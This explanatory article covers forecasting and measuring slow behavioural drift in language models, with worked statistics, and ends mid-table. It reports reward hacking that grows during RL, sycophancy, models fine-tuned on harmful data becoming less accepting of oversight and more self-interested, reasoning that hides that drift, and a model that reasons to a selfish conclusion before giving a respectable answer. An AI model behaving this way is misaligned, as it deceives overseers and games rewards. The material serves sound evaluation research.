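# Forecasting slow changes in the behaviour of AI systems during training and after release

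## What changes in an AI system, and on what timescale

A large language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Billions of numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities. Training gradually changes the weights, and with them the model's habits, such as how often it flatters a user, refuses a request or cheats on a test. Forecasting such changes means stating in advance what a test of the model will show, for instance at the end of a half-finished training run, in the next version, or after six months of public use. This is narrower than predicting when AI in general will reach some level of ability, and it relies on different evidence, namely saved copies of one model, training logs, and the same test repeated many times.

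### Weights, runs and checkpoints

A training run is one complete execution of a training procedure, from the starting weights to the last update. At each step, an algorithm called the optimizer uses a batch of data to work out which way to move each weight to improve the model's score, then moves it a very small distance. The learning rate scales that distance. The training recipe is everything that defines the run: the starting model, the data and their order, and settings such as the learning rate.

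Developers periodically save a copy of the model's weights during training, called a checkpoint. Checkpoints are a forecaster's main source of data, because anyone who has them can test the model as it was at step 10,000, for example, using a test devised long after that step.

### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) reports that the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scheme for grading what developers disclose, counts each identifiable step that substantively changes the model as a stage. A stage usually has its own data and objective, and starts from the previous stage's weights.

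Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its makers released the data, intermediate checkpoints and training logs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how training began with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and computer code. Midtraining followed, on 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code and question answering, and then a short stage on long documents. These stages produce a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

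Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it trains on pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and the optimizer makes high-scoring answers more likely. The largest Olmo 3 model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 processors, about 47 for the base model and 9 for post-training. Not every model goes through all these stages in this order. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the released checkpoints of Apertus 1.5 8B, whose developers put RL before DPO, and one branch of Olmo 3 skips SFT. A forecast that assumes a standard sequence of stages can therefore start from a false assumption.

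Training software automatically logs some quantities. The main one in pretraining and SFT is the loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the token that actually came next, and in reinforcement learning it is the average reward. Neither is a behaviour rate, which is the share of sampled responses that show a given behaviour. To measure a behaviour rate, someone has to define the behaviour, choose prompts, sample responses and classify them, so many studies measure it at only a handful of checkpoints.

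*Countdown-Code* (2026), a typical record, tracks reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task. On a set of programming problems, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 0.03 before the extra training to 0.38 after reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 0.03 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.17 after reinforcement learning. The reward curve alone could not have shown these increases, because a successful hack earns the same reward as an honest solution. But one measurement per stage doesn't show whether the rate rose steadily or within a few hundred steps, which a forecaster would need to know.

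Measuring models after each training stage can show that what looked like one behaviour is actually two. Many researchers have attributed sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user's opinion, to post-training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages, each made up of a base model and its post-trained descendants. One test added a claim such as "I think the answer is B" to multiple-choice prompts, and another raised an objection after the model had answered. Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. Dropping a stated answer after a bare objection was largely absent from base models but appeared in every post-trained checkpoint. The models were all of modest size and the tests used only multiple-choice questions.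 Still, a single pooled "sycophancy rate" would have combined a behaviour from pretraining with one from post-training, making it impossible to track either separately.

### Four time axes

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, a review with some small experiments, treats a language model as a system that evolves on three "clocks". The depth clock counts the layers of computation that turn an input into a prediction, the training clock counts optimizer steps, and the generation clock counts the tokens the model writes. Forecasts of behaviour can leave out the depth clock because it finishes before a token appears. The other two matter a great deal, but a forecaster also needs two axes that Farid does not include, successive versions and calendar time.

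The weights change at every step of a training run, and so does the optimizer's record of earlier updates. The learning rate usually changes too. For the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, it rose for 2,000 steps and then fell to a tenth of its peak over the rest of pretraining. The architecture stays fixed, and the objective usually does too.

Nearly anything can change between successive versions of a model, which may continue training from the old weights or start from scratch. After releasing Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues continued their best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. Olmo 3 itself inherited no weights. It used new pretraining data and was pretrained with a context window of 8,192 tokens, up from 4,096 for OLMo 2. A trend line drawn through version numbers may combine both kinds of change without distinguishing them, and it seldom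 has more than a few points.

People most often misattribute changes along the axis of calendar time after release. Weights do not change unless someone updates them, but the behaviour users see also depends on other things. The operator may rewrite the system prompt (standing instructions that precede each conversation), swap a search tool or tighten a filter. A memory feature may accumulate notes about each user, and users may begin asking for different things. Even one setting can matter. Farid sampled text from GPT-2, an old and small model, at various "temperatures", a setting that controls how often the program picks less likely tokens. By an automatic measure of repetition and surprise, 82% of the texts were coherent at a temperature of 0.8, and fewer than 25% at 0.6 or at 0.9, all with identical weights. A provider can also put new weights behind an old product name, which is a change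 on the version axis, however it looks to users.

Within a conversation the weights stay fixed, but the context grows because the software feeds every message and reply back in as input. The growing context alone can change behaviour considerably. For example, when GPT-2 falls into repeating a phrase, each repetition makes the next one more likely. Farid compared the raw scores from which the model computes probabilities, measuring the repeated token's lead over its nearest rival and taking the smallest lead in each cycle of the phrase. The median was 0.36 in the second cycle, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. A new conversation starts without the earlier context, unless a memory feature carries some of it over.

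### Notation: state, behaviour and measurement

A small amount of notation serves for all four axes. Let $x_t$ be the hidden state at time $t$: everything in the system that can change and that affects what it will do next. Let $d_t$ be whatever arrives from outside at that time, such as a batch of training data or a user's message. Then

$$x_{t+1} = F_t(x_t, d_t), \qquad b_t = g(x_t), \qquad y_t = b_t + e_t.$$

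The rule $F_t$ updates the state from one step to the next. The behaviour rate $b_t$ is the share of responses that would show the behaviour under unlimited sampling from a stated set of prompts. The measurement $y_t$ is the rate found in a finite test, and $e_t$ is the noise in that measurement. If the true rate is 10% and the test draws 400 independent responses, $e_t$ has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, so readings of 8% and 12% from an unchanged model would not be unusual.

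In training, $x_t$ consists of the weights together with the optimizer's memory, which is how *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) writes it. Farid gives the update of the weights $\theta$ as

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t P_t \nabla L(\theta_t; B_t),$$

where $B_t$ is the batch of data, $\nabla L$ is the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), $P_t$ rescales it for each weight using past gradients, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. In a conversation the weights are constants and $x_t$ is the text so far. After release it is the system prompt, the tools, the settings and the stored memory.

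The state is "hidden" in the sense that nobody can work out $b_t$ by looking at the model's weights, even though the model's owner can read every one of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "interpretability gap". The state may still be useful to a forecaster, because there are good reasons to think that past behaviour rates are not always enough.

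In their sycophancy measurements, Yao and colleagues define a model's firmness as how strongly it favours its own answer over the one the user suggests, in log-odds, and the push as how much the suggestion reduces that firmness. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as its firmness. Suppose the push is 1 and further training reduces the firmness from 3 to 1.1. The model keeps its answer both times, so its recorded behaviour doesn't change, but it is now very close to switching. *Training, learning and inference* (2026) reports a similar result for whole training runs. In 13 runs of nanoGPT, a program for training small language models, training states with similar loss, accuracy or step count led to different capabilities later.

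A model's internal state can also change substantially while its behaviour stays the same. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed a 1.5-billion-weight model through two trillion tokens of pretraining and recorded which of its internal units (neurons) responded most to each of 169 elements of the Python language. For the 16 elements where the grammar dictates what comes next, the loss settled within the first 4% of training, but the sets of neurons kept changing until the end for all 169. The study has one author, covers one model and measures behaviour only as loss at particular positions. Still, it is a reason not to read every internal change as a sign that behaviour is about to change.

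### What "slow" means

A change is slow here relative to something faster. Farid borrows the idea of a slow-fast system, in which a few quantities change so slowly that they can be treated as constant while the others go through their whole motion. A model writes an entire reply with fixed weights. One training step then changes the weights by an amount proportional to the learning rate, which is typically a few ten-thousandths or less. So the weights are the slow part and the individual outputs are the fast part. A behaviour rate is an average over many outputs, so it should change slowly, as the weights do.

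Individual updates are also noisy, and much of their motion cancels, so a slow forecast has to predict the net movement that remains. Wilam studied a model trained at a constant learning rate of 0.0003, with a type of optimizer that moves each weight by roughly that much per step. A thousand steps in the same direction would move a weight by 0.3, while a thousand in random directions would leave it about 0.0095 from where it began. In the one layer Wilam measured, the real displacement was 51 to 67% of the random figure, or around 2% of the distance travelled. Over longer stretches, the cancelling grew stronger as training went on.

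Farid names two cases in which the separation between fast and slow processes can fail. In the first, a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, so something resembling learning happens within a conversation. The second is self-training, where text the model wrote becomes training data and the fast process starts to drive the slow one. Reinforcement learning does this by design, since the model's current behaviour determines which answers it trains on next.

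Farid also warns against applying theorems from physics wholesale, because the data and the learning-rate schedule change during training, and the rule $F_t$ changes with them. A process whose statistical rules change over time is nonstationary, and forecasts based on its past behaviour can be wrong.

### Drift, abrupt change and noise

Drift is a change in a behaviour rate over time that is larger than sampling noise. The same test applies to internal quantities. Wilam generated the set of test prompts twice and compared the results at the same checkpoint. The two sets of neurons differed by 16% even though the model had not changed, so only turnover beyond that figure counted as change. Between checkpoints 20,000 to 30,000 steps apart, this further turnover was 40% early in the record and 30% near its end.

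A change is abrupt if most of it happens in a small part of the run. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports an abrupt change in Pythia-1.4B, where an internal measure dropped to near zero between one checkpoint and the next and varied far less afterwards. The run had 19 checkpoints, spaced roughly evenly in the logarithm of the step, so "abrupt" here can only mean faster than the gaps between them. In grokking, a small network's accuracy on new examples jumps long after its training loss has levelled off, but, as Farid notes in a review, measures inside the network improve steadily before the jump. Some apparent leaps in ability between smaller and larger models come partly from all-or-nothing scoring. Gradual change in $x_t$ can therefore underlie a jump in $y_t$, and in such cases there may be something to extrapolate.

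### Forecasting and monitoring

Monitoring detects a change by comparing the latest measurement with earlier ones. A forecast made at time $t$ predicts a value or a range for a later measurement, $y_{t+h}$, where $h$ is the horizon. Monitoring is enough for many purposes. If a nightly test finds that cheating has risen from 3% to 12%, the developer can stop the run and go back to a checkpoint. But monitoring does not help when the change does harm as soon as it happens, or when continuing the training run just to see whether behaviour changes would be too expensive.

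A forecast can cover events that have already happened, provided the forecaster hasn't seen the results. Wilam wrote down nine predictions, each with the result that would refute it, before reading checkpoints that already existed. The predictions assumed that the sets of neurons would settle during training, and the checkpoints showed that they did not. Most forecasts are also conditional on the recipe staying as planned, because people choose the future data and settings.

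A concrete question can go with each axis:

- Steps within a run: from the checkpoints in the first fifth of a reinforcement-learning run, what share of coding answers will exploit the tests at the last checkpoint?
- Successive versions: if a developer extends a finished run by three weeks, as with Olmo 3.1, how much more or less often will the new version abandon a correct answer when a user objects?
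- Calendar time: with the weights fixed and a memory feature newly switched on, what share of replies to returning users will be flattering three months from now?
- Turns within a conversation: if a model has kept its correct answer through two objections, how likely is it to keep it through ten?

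## Measuring behaviour finely enough to detect drift

The answer to each of these forecasting questions is a behaviour rate or a change in one, so a forecast can be checked only as precisely as the test can measure. The tester samples responses to a fixed set of test questions, a grader (usually another language model) labels them, and the average label is the measured rate $y_t$. The difference between the measured rates at two dates is the real change plus errors from sampling, the choice of test questions, the grader and the software that runs the model.

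### Sampling error and the smallest detectable change

Suppose 2% of a model's responses are flattering, and a tester samples 1,000 independent responses at each of two dates. The standard error of a rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent responses is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 0.44 percentage points here. The difference between the two rates has a standard error of 0.63 points, because both rates have sampling error.

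A conventional test at the 5% level counts a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. But noise lowers the measured difference as often as it raises it, so a true change of exactly that size would pass only half the time. To pass 80% of the time (the usual standard, called 80% power), the true change must be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

$$\Delta_{\min} = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}} \approx 1.8 \text{ points}.$$

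The formula for the minimum detectable drift assumes the variance of a 2% rate at both dates. Allowing for the greater variance at higher rates raises the smallest detectable increase to about 2.2 percentage points, so the rate of flattery would have to more than double before the test reliably detected the change. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many responses, so tracking rare behaviours requires large samples. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent responses from each model.

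### Repeated questions

Few tests have 1,000 separate questions. Twenty samples of each of 50 questions also make 1,000 responses, but some questions invite flattery and others don't, so responses to the same question resemble each other and carry less information. The usual correction multiplies the variance by the design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$. Here $m$ is the number of responses per question. The correlation $\rho$ is 0 if responses to one question are no more alike than responses to different questions, and 1 if they always agree. If the tester draws 50 new questions at each date, the example becomes:

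| $\rho$ | Design effect | Equivalent independent responses | Minimum detectable drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 1.8 points |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 345 | 3.0 points |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 149 | 4.5 points |

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage.

Asking the same questions at both dates helps, because a question that invites flattery does so both times and subtracting one score from the other removes its effect. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, finds that two models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable if the tester ignores the pairing and samples each problem once. Pairing the answers and averaging many samples per problem reduces this to between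 2 and 4 points. Even with pairing, repeating a question can add less information than asking a new one, because the change itself can vary from question to question. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment with 13 repeats of each task, the design effect for paired differences ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, so at the upper end 13 repeats gave barely more information than one.

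Wang also reduces noise by averaging results over consecutive checkpoints. Two training runs began from the same checkpoint, and one seemed to do better on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. With one answer per task, the difference was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5, but it also makes any change within those five harder to date.

The choice of questions counts as error only when a claim extends beyond the questions in the benchmark. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which has wider error bars. A forecast about users' conversations needs an estimate of accuracy on the wider population.

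### Changes in the grader or the server

If a grader makes the same errors at both dates, those errors shrink the measured drift but don't create drift on their own. If the grader flags a share $s$ of the responses that show the behaviour and a share $f$ of those that don't, the measured rate is $f + (s-f)b_t$, where $b_t$ is the true rate at date $t$. The measured change is therefore $s-f$ times the true change. One of Kaplan's graders, for example, flagged 77% of known harmful medical answers and none of the correct ones, so it would turn a true rise of 10 percentage points into a measured rise of 7.7.

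The cancellation fails if someone replaces the grader between the two dates. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three models grade 141 responses to prompts from a safety benchmark. Disagreement among the graders, including over particular responses and prompt wordings, made up 73% of the variance in the average score. In Kaplan's data, the grader contributed only 2 to 16% of the noise. The two findings are compatible because Kaplan had one grader score the same replies twice, which measures how consistent it is with itself.

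Even a fixed grader can give misleading scores if the model's style changes. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that prestige cues in a text shifted an AI annotator's scores by 12 to 13 points. A model that had only learned to sound more authoritative could seem to have drifted.

The software that serves a model can also change its answers while the weights stay the same. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a bug began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to wrongly configured servers on August 5, 2025. After a routine change in how the company spread traffic across servers, the share reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation, and the company concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Even if the bug had spoiled every misdirected answer, a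 0.8% fault rate would lower an average score by less than a point, a drop too small to detect in the worked example above.

Product settings caused similar trouble in 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of its coding tool on March 4 and restored it on April 7 after complaints. In April the company also added a system prompt instruction to shorten answers. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's tests were too narrow to detect the resulting 3% drop in quality.

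### How much an unchanged model varies

*Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) measures how much answers differ when nobody has changed the model. Nicholson calls this variation "baseline behavioural drift", but it is noise, the $e_t$ that real drift must exceed.

The study used gpt-4o-mini through OpenAI's public interface and llama3.1-8b on a local machine. The prompts were of five types: loosely specified summaries, loosely specified advice, light constraints such as a three-line haiku, requests for a style, and hard constraints such as a translation in exactly two sentences. One set had 100 prompts with 30 runs each, and a smaller set had 25 prompts with 20 runs each. Nicholson repeated prompts exactly, reworded them slightly, or fed the previous answer back in, and counted distinct answers as a fraction of runs:

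| Model | Temperature | Same prompt | Reworded prompt | Previous answer fed back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 0 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| llama3.1-8b | 0 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.7 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| llama3.1-8b | 0.7 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

A fraction of 0.24 means five to seven different answers in 20 to 30 runs, even though at temperature 0 the program should always pick the most probable token and so give one answer per prompt. Nicholson attributes part of this variation to serving software, which may, for instance, slightly alter the arithmetic by processing several users' requests together. But the differences were small. On average, two gpt-4o-mini answers to the same prompt at temperature 0 shared 89% of their combined vocabulary, and two llama3.1-8b answers shared 97%.

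These figures are weak evidence of behaviour rates. The measure counts two refusals in different words as different answers, but it hardly registers an inserted "not" that can reverse an answer's meaning. Nicholson acknowledges both problems, yet describes the measure as a lower bound on behavioural drift, which it can't be if harmless paraphrase inflates it. The figures do show that a single run at temperature 0 is still only a sample.

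### Drift at known doses

Kaplan accounted for most of these errors and tested the method on drift of known strength. The test used Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase. Kaplan fine-tuned each model on 6,000 medical questions with answers and varied the dose, the share of answers that were subtly harmful, using eleven values from 0 to 100% for Qwen and four for Llama. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same.

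The 0% version, fine-tuned on sound data, served as the reference because fine-tuning alone can change a model. Llama's 0% version had a refusal rate on harmful requests 19 points lower than the original model's. Comparing the harmful versions with the original would have included that drop in the measured effect of the bad advice.

Kaplan measured three dimensions of behaviour:

- Self-interest: does the model decline options that would give it more resources, access or influence than its task needs? (30 questions, each in six wordings)
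- Oversight: does it accept being stopped or modified? (30 questions, each in six wordings)
- Harmful requests: does it refuse them? (35 single questions from HarmBench, a standard test)

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct graded the replies, and each dimension's score is the percentage it graded "aligned". Kaplan computed the error bars by resampling whole questions, so six wordings of one question did not count as six pieces of evidence.

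Each version of a model answered every prompt twice. This allows a null test, because the true difference between two samples from the same model is zero. Across 40 configurations, the 95% interval for that difference should exclude zero about twice by chance. It excluded zero twice for self-interest, once for oversight and never for harmful requests.

The minimum detectable drift depended on the model's starting rate of aligned answers. With reasoning on, Qwen gave the aligned answer to about 95% of the self-interest questions, and the test could detect a change of about 3 points. With reasoning off, or with Llama, the starting rates were lower and the answers varied more, so the test could only detect changes of about 6.5 to 11 points. Detecting a 5-point change in those cases would take 50 to 140 questions. For harmful requests, the minimum detectable drift was 11 to 23 points.

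These figures probably overstate how well a reading repeats from one session to another. Readings for the unmodified Qwen differed by up to 3 points between servers. In three separate experiments, Kaplan measured the self-interest drift of the 75% version of Qwen without reasoning as 30.4, 20.9 and 22.9 points. The second reading falls just outside the first's 95% interval of 21.2 to 39.7.

### One overall score or several

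Before the main experiments, Kaplan tested the original Qwen and its 0% and 100% versions on 47 questions covering seven dimensions. The 100% version's overall score fell by 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4, so the overall score showed no detectable drift. But its self-interest score fell by about 18 points and its oversight score by about 16, though the oversight result was borderline. Because the seven dimensions are weighted equally, an 18-point fall in one lowers the average by only 2.6 points. Detecting a shift that small in the overall score would have taken roughly 400 questions.

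Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight for the main study because they had moved most. The largest of several noisy changes tends to be overestimated, so the drift had to be measured again on new questions. On those, the 100% version's self-interest drift with reasoning on was 12 points rather than 18. The oversight drift was too small to be sure of.

Scoring each dimension separately increases the risk of false alarms. Seven independent tests at the 5% level have a 30% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, offers standard corrections that require stronger evidence from each test. The simplest correction for seven dimensions raises the minimum detectable drift in each by about a quarter. That loss of sensitivity is modest when drift is concentrated in a few dimensions, but an overall score would do better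 if every dimension slipped a little in the same direction.

### How reasoning hid the change

Kaplan tested the same fine-tuned versions of Qwen with reasoning switched on and off. The table gives self-interest drift in points relative to each model's 0% version:

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
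| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning off, Qwen's behaviour drifted steadily as the share of harmful training data grew, but testing only with reasoning on would have suggested that Qwen resisted the harmful data until it made up nearly all of the training set. Kaplan also took readings from inside the network, along a direction associated with power-seeking. At 75% harmful data, both the internal reading and behaviour without reasoning had moved 71% of the way to their values at 100%. But fine-tuning on correct advice alone moved the internal reading about twice as far as the further shift caused by harmful content, so the reading is a poor sign of harm without a matched comparison.

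In a separate experiment at the 75% dose, drift fell from 21 points with no reasoning to 5 with at most 256 tokens of reasoning, even though the program usually stopped the model before it had finished. Meaningless filler of the same length, such as repeated dots, seemed to remove about 45% as much drift as real reasoning, but that estimate is uncertain. In fewer than 2% of replies, the model reasoned its way to a selfish conclusion and then gave a respectable answer.

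Kaplan offers several explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers without it. Reasoning may also give the original safety training more influence over the answer. Or it may push every version towards 100% aligned, leaving little room for differences, but that can't account for a gap of 30 points. Fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning would test the first explanation. Nobody yet knows whether drift is hidden as completely in larger models. Anyone tracking a model over time has to use the same reasoning setting at both dates, or a change of setting will look like a change in the weights.

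### Question sets and behaviour in use

Even with all these error bars, a set of written questions may be a poor stand-in for what happens when people use a model. Researchers at Princeton University, drawing on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, point to a growing number of field reports that benchmark results differ from the outcomes of deployed AI agents. Messing concedes that statistics cannot close such a gap. For example, a toxicity test that leaves out coded hate speech can be very precise and still miss part of the problem.

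Kaplan's argument about imperfect graders is a partial reply, because detecting drift requires only a measure that can be applied both before and after, even if it is imperfect. Kaplan also concedes that the main experiments covered three of eight planned dimensions, all in chat, and had no real users' questions for comparison. Two AI judges rated the questions 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Across the 30 self-interest questions, however, the more test-like ones showed no more or less drift than the others.

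The reply works better for detection than for forecasting. A fixed set of questions can show that something changed, but the size of the measured change depends on which questions the tester chose. Questions that the model nearly always answers well may barely show an early decline, while questions where a small change in the model can flip its answer exaggerate one. A 30-point drift on Kaplan's questions therefore does not imply a 30-point drift in ordinary conversations, which are harder to measure directly. After its 2025 bugs, Anthropic said it would continuously run quality evaluations on the systems that serve users, but also said that its privacy controls limit when engineers may look at the conversations.

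## Simple statistical forecasts and tests on held-out data

After a tester has asked a model the same questions at several checkpoints, the simplest forecast of the next result uses only the earlier results. It requires no access to the model's weights and no theory of training. More elaborate methods are worth the extra effort only if they forecast more accurately, and often they don't. *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple forecasts, cites a finding that half of the forecasts at several businesses were no better than assuming no change.

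Suppose a model's rate of flattery is 4, 5, 5, 7, 8 and 9% at six evenly spaced checkpoints, and the developer wants to predict the rate at the eighth. When the eighth checkpoint is later measured, the rate is 10.5%.

### Forecasts from past readings alone

The persistence forecast repeats the last reading, and the historical mean gives every reading equal weight:

$$\hat y_{t+h} = y_t \quad\text{(persistence)}, \qquad \hat y_{t+h} = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} y_i \quad\text{(mean)}.$$

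For the flattery series, persistence forecasts 9% and the mean forecasts 6.3% at every horizon $h$. Nau's *Notes on forecasting with moving averages* describes the two methods as opposite extremes. The mean is the best forecast if the true rate never changes and the readings differ only because of noise. Persistence is best if the readings are exact and the true rate moves randomly, with no tendency to rise or fall.

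Simple exponential smoothing lies between them. It keeps a running level $\ell_t$, moves it part of the way towards each new reading, and uses the latest level as the forecast:

$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}, \qquad \hat y_{t+h} = \ell_t.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the forecast is the latest reading, which is persistence. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a starting level of 4, the level rises to 4.5, 4.75, 5.88, 6.94 and then 7.97, so the forecast is about 8.0%. The best $\alpha$ depends on how much of the movement is measurement noise. If the true rate takes random steps about as large as the noise, the best value is 0.62. If the steps are a fifth as large as the noise, the best value is 0.18, and a single reading should barely change the forecast.

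None of these three forecasts can continue a trend. Linear drift does, by extending the line from the first reading to the last:

$$\hat y_{t+h} = y_t + h\,\frac{y_t - y_1}{t-1} = 9 + 2 \times \frac{9-4}{5} = 11\%.$$

The method's name is conventional. It extends the line even if the past rise is no larger than sampling noise, and an error in either end point changes the line's slope.

A straight line eventually gives absurd results: this one reaches 100% flattery after another 91 checkpoints. The damped trend, which Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie published in 1985, lets the slope fade. It smooths both a level and a slope $r_t$, and shrinks the slope by a factor $\phi$ below 1 at every step:

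$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1} + \phi r_{t-1}), \qquad r_t = \beta(\ell_t - \ell_{t-1}) + (1-\beta)\phi r_{t-1},$$

$$\hat y_{t+h} = \ell_t + (\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h)\, r_t.$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the level is the last reading, 9, and the slope is the last change, 1. With $\phi = 0.8$ the forecast is $9 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 10.44\%$, and at long horizons it levels off at 13%.

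Another way to keep forecasts below 100% is to draw the straight line in log-odds, $\ln\frac{y}{1-y}$, and convert the result back to a percentage. On the flattery series this gives 12.3% instead of 11%, so the choice of scale can matter as much as the choice of method. The forecast is higher because, while the rate is low, equal steps in log-odds become increasingly large steps in percentage points.

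### Stable and wandering rates

A forecast also needs a range, and the width of the range depends on whether anything pulls the behaviour back to a usual level. In the first-order autoregressive model, AR(1), the next reading is

$$y_{t+1} = \mu + a\,(y_t - \mu) + u_{t+1},$$

where $\mu$ is the long-run mean and $u_{t+1}$ is a random shock with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The forecast is $\mu + a^h(y_t - \mu)$. If $a = 0.8$, then 80% of any deviation from the mean survives to the next checkpoint and 64% to the one after. If $a = 1$, the mean drops out of the equation and the rate follows a random walk.

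In a random walk every shock stays in the rate at full strength, so the variance of the forecast error is the sum of $h$ equal variances. In a stable AR(1), with $a$ between −1 and 1, old shocks fade and the sum approaches a limit:

$$\text{random walk: } h\sigma^2, \qquad \text{stable AR(1): } \sigma^2\,\frac{1-a^{2h}}{1-a^2} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\sigma^2}{1-a^2}.$$

For shocks of 1 percentage point and $a = 0.8$, the standard deviation of the forecast error grows as follows:

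| Horizon (checkpoints) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| Stable AR(1) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

A stable AR(1) suits behaviour that something keeps correcting, such as flattery that an operator reduces by tightening the system prompt whenever it rises. A random walk suits behaviour where each change becomes the new starting point. From a rate of 9%, the random walk's 95% range after 100 checkpoints is about 20 points either way, which includes impossible rates below zero. The AR(1) forecast returns to its mean, with a 95% range of about 3.3 points either way.

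A short series is seldom enough to tell which model is right. A least-squares fit of an AR(1) to the five successive pairs in the flattery series gives $a = 1$ exactly, plus a constant of 1 point per checkpoint. This is a random walk with a trend, and its forecast is again 11%. But the standard error of $a$ is about 0.25, so $a = 0.7$ would also fit reasonably well. Measurement noise also biases the fit, because an unusually high reading tends to be followed by a lower one, which makes a rate that follows a random walk look as if it were returning to a mean.

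ARIMA models contain most of these forecasts as special cases. An ARIMA($p,d,q$) model first takes differences between successive readings $d$ times, then predicts the result from its own last $p$ values and the last $q$ shocks. For $d=1$, with $\Delta y_t = y_t - y_{t-1}$,

$$\Delta y_t = c + \sum_{i=1}^{p} a_i\,\Delta y_{t-i} + u_t + \sum_{j=1}^{q} \theta_j\,u_{t-j}.$$

ARIMA(0,1,0) is the random walk. Its forecast is persistence if the constant $c$ is zero and a linear trend otherwise. ARIMA(0,1,1) without a constant gives exponential smoothing, and ARIMA(1,0,0) is the AR(1) model.

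Software can choose $p$ and $q$ by the corrected Akaike criterion (AICc), which favours a close fit and penalises each parameter. Part of the penalty is $2k(k+1)/(n-k-1)$ for $k$ parameters and $n$ data points. For the flattery series, which has five changes ($n=5$), this term is 6 with two parameters (the constant and the noise variance), 24 with three, and undefined with four because the denominator is zero. Six checkpoints therefore support very little beyond a trend. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, run most of these baselines on yearly and monthly benchmark scores, and forecast only where they have at least five years or twelve months of unbroken history.

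Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) argue in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that ARIMA handles nonstationary data only by differencing, which anyone can apply before using another method. They therefore object to the claim, made by some writers, that ARIMA can handle nonstationary data in general. Differencing removes a steady trend but doesn't show when that trend is about to change.

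### The skill score

The skill score compares a forecast's error with the error of persistence on the same case:

$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the forecast}}{\text{error of persistence}}.$$

At the eighth checkpoint the rate is 10.5%, so persistence misses by 1.5 points.

| Forecast | Value | Error (points) | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 6.3% | 4.17 | −1.78 |
| Smoothing, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 8.0% | 2.53 | −0.69 |
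| Persistence | 9.0% | 1.50 | 0 |
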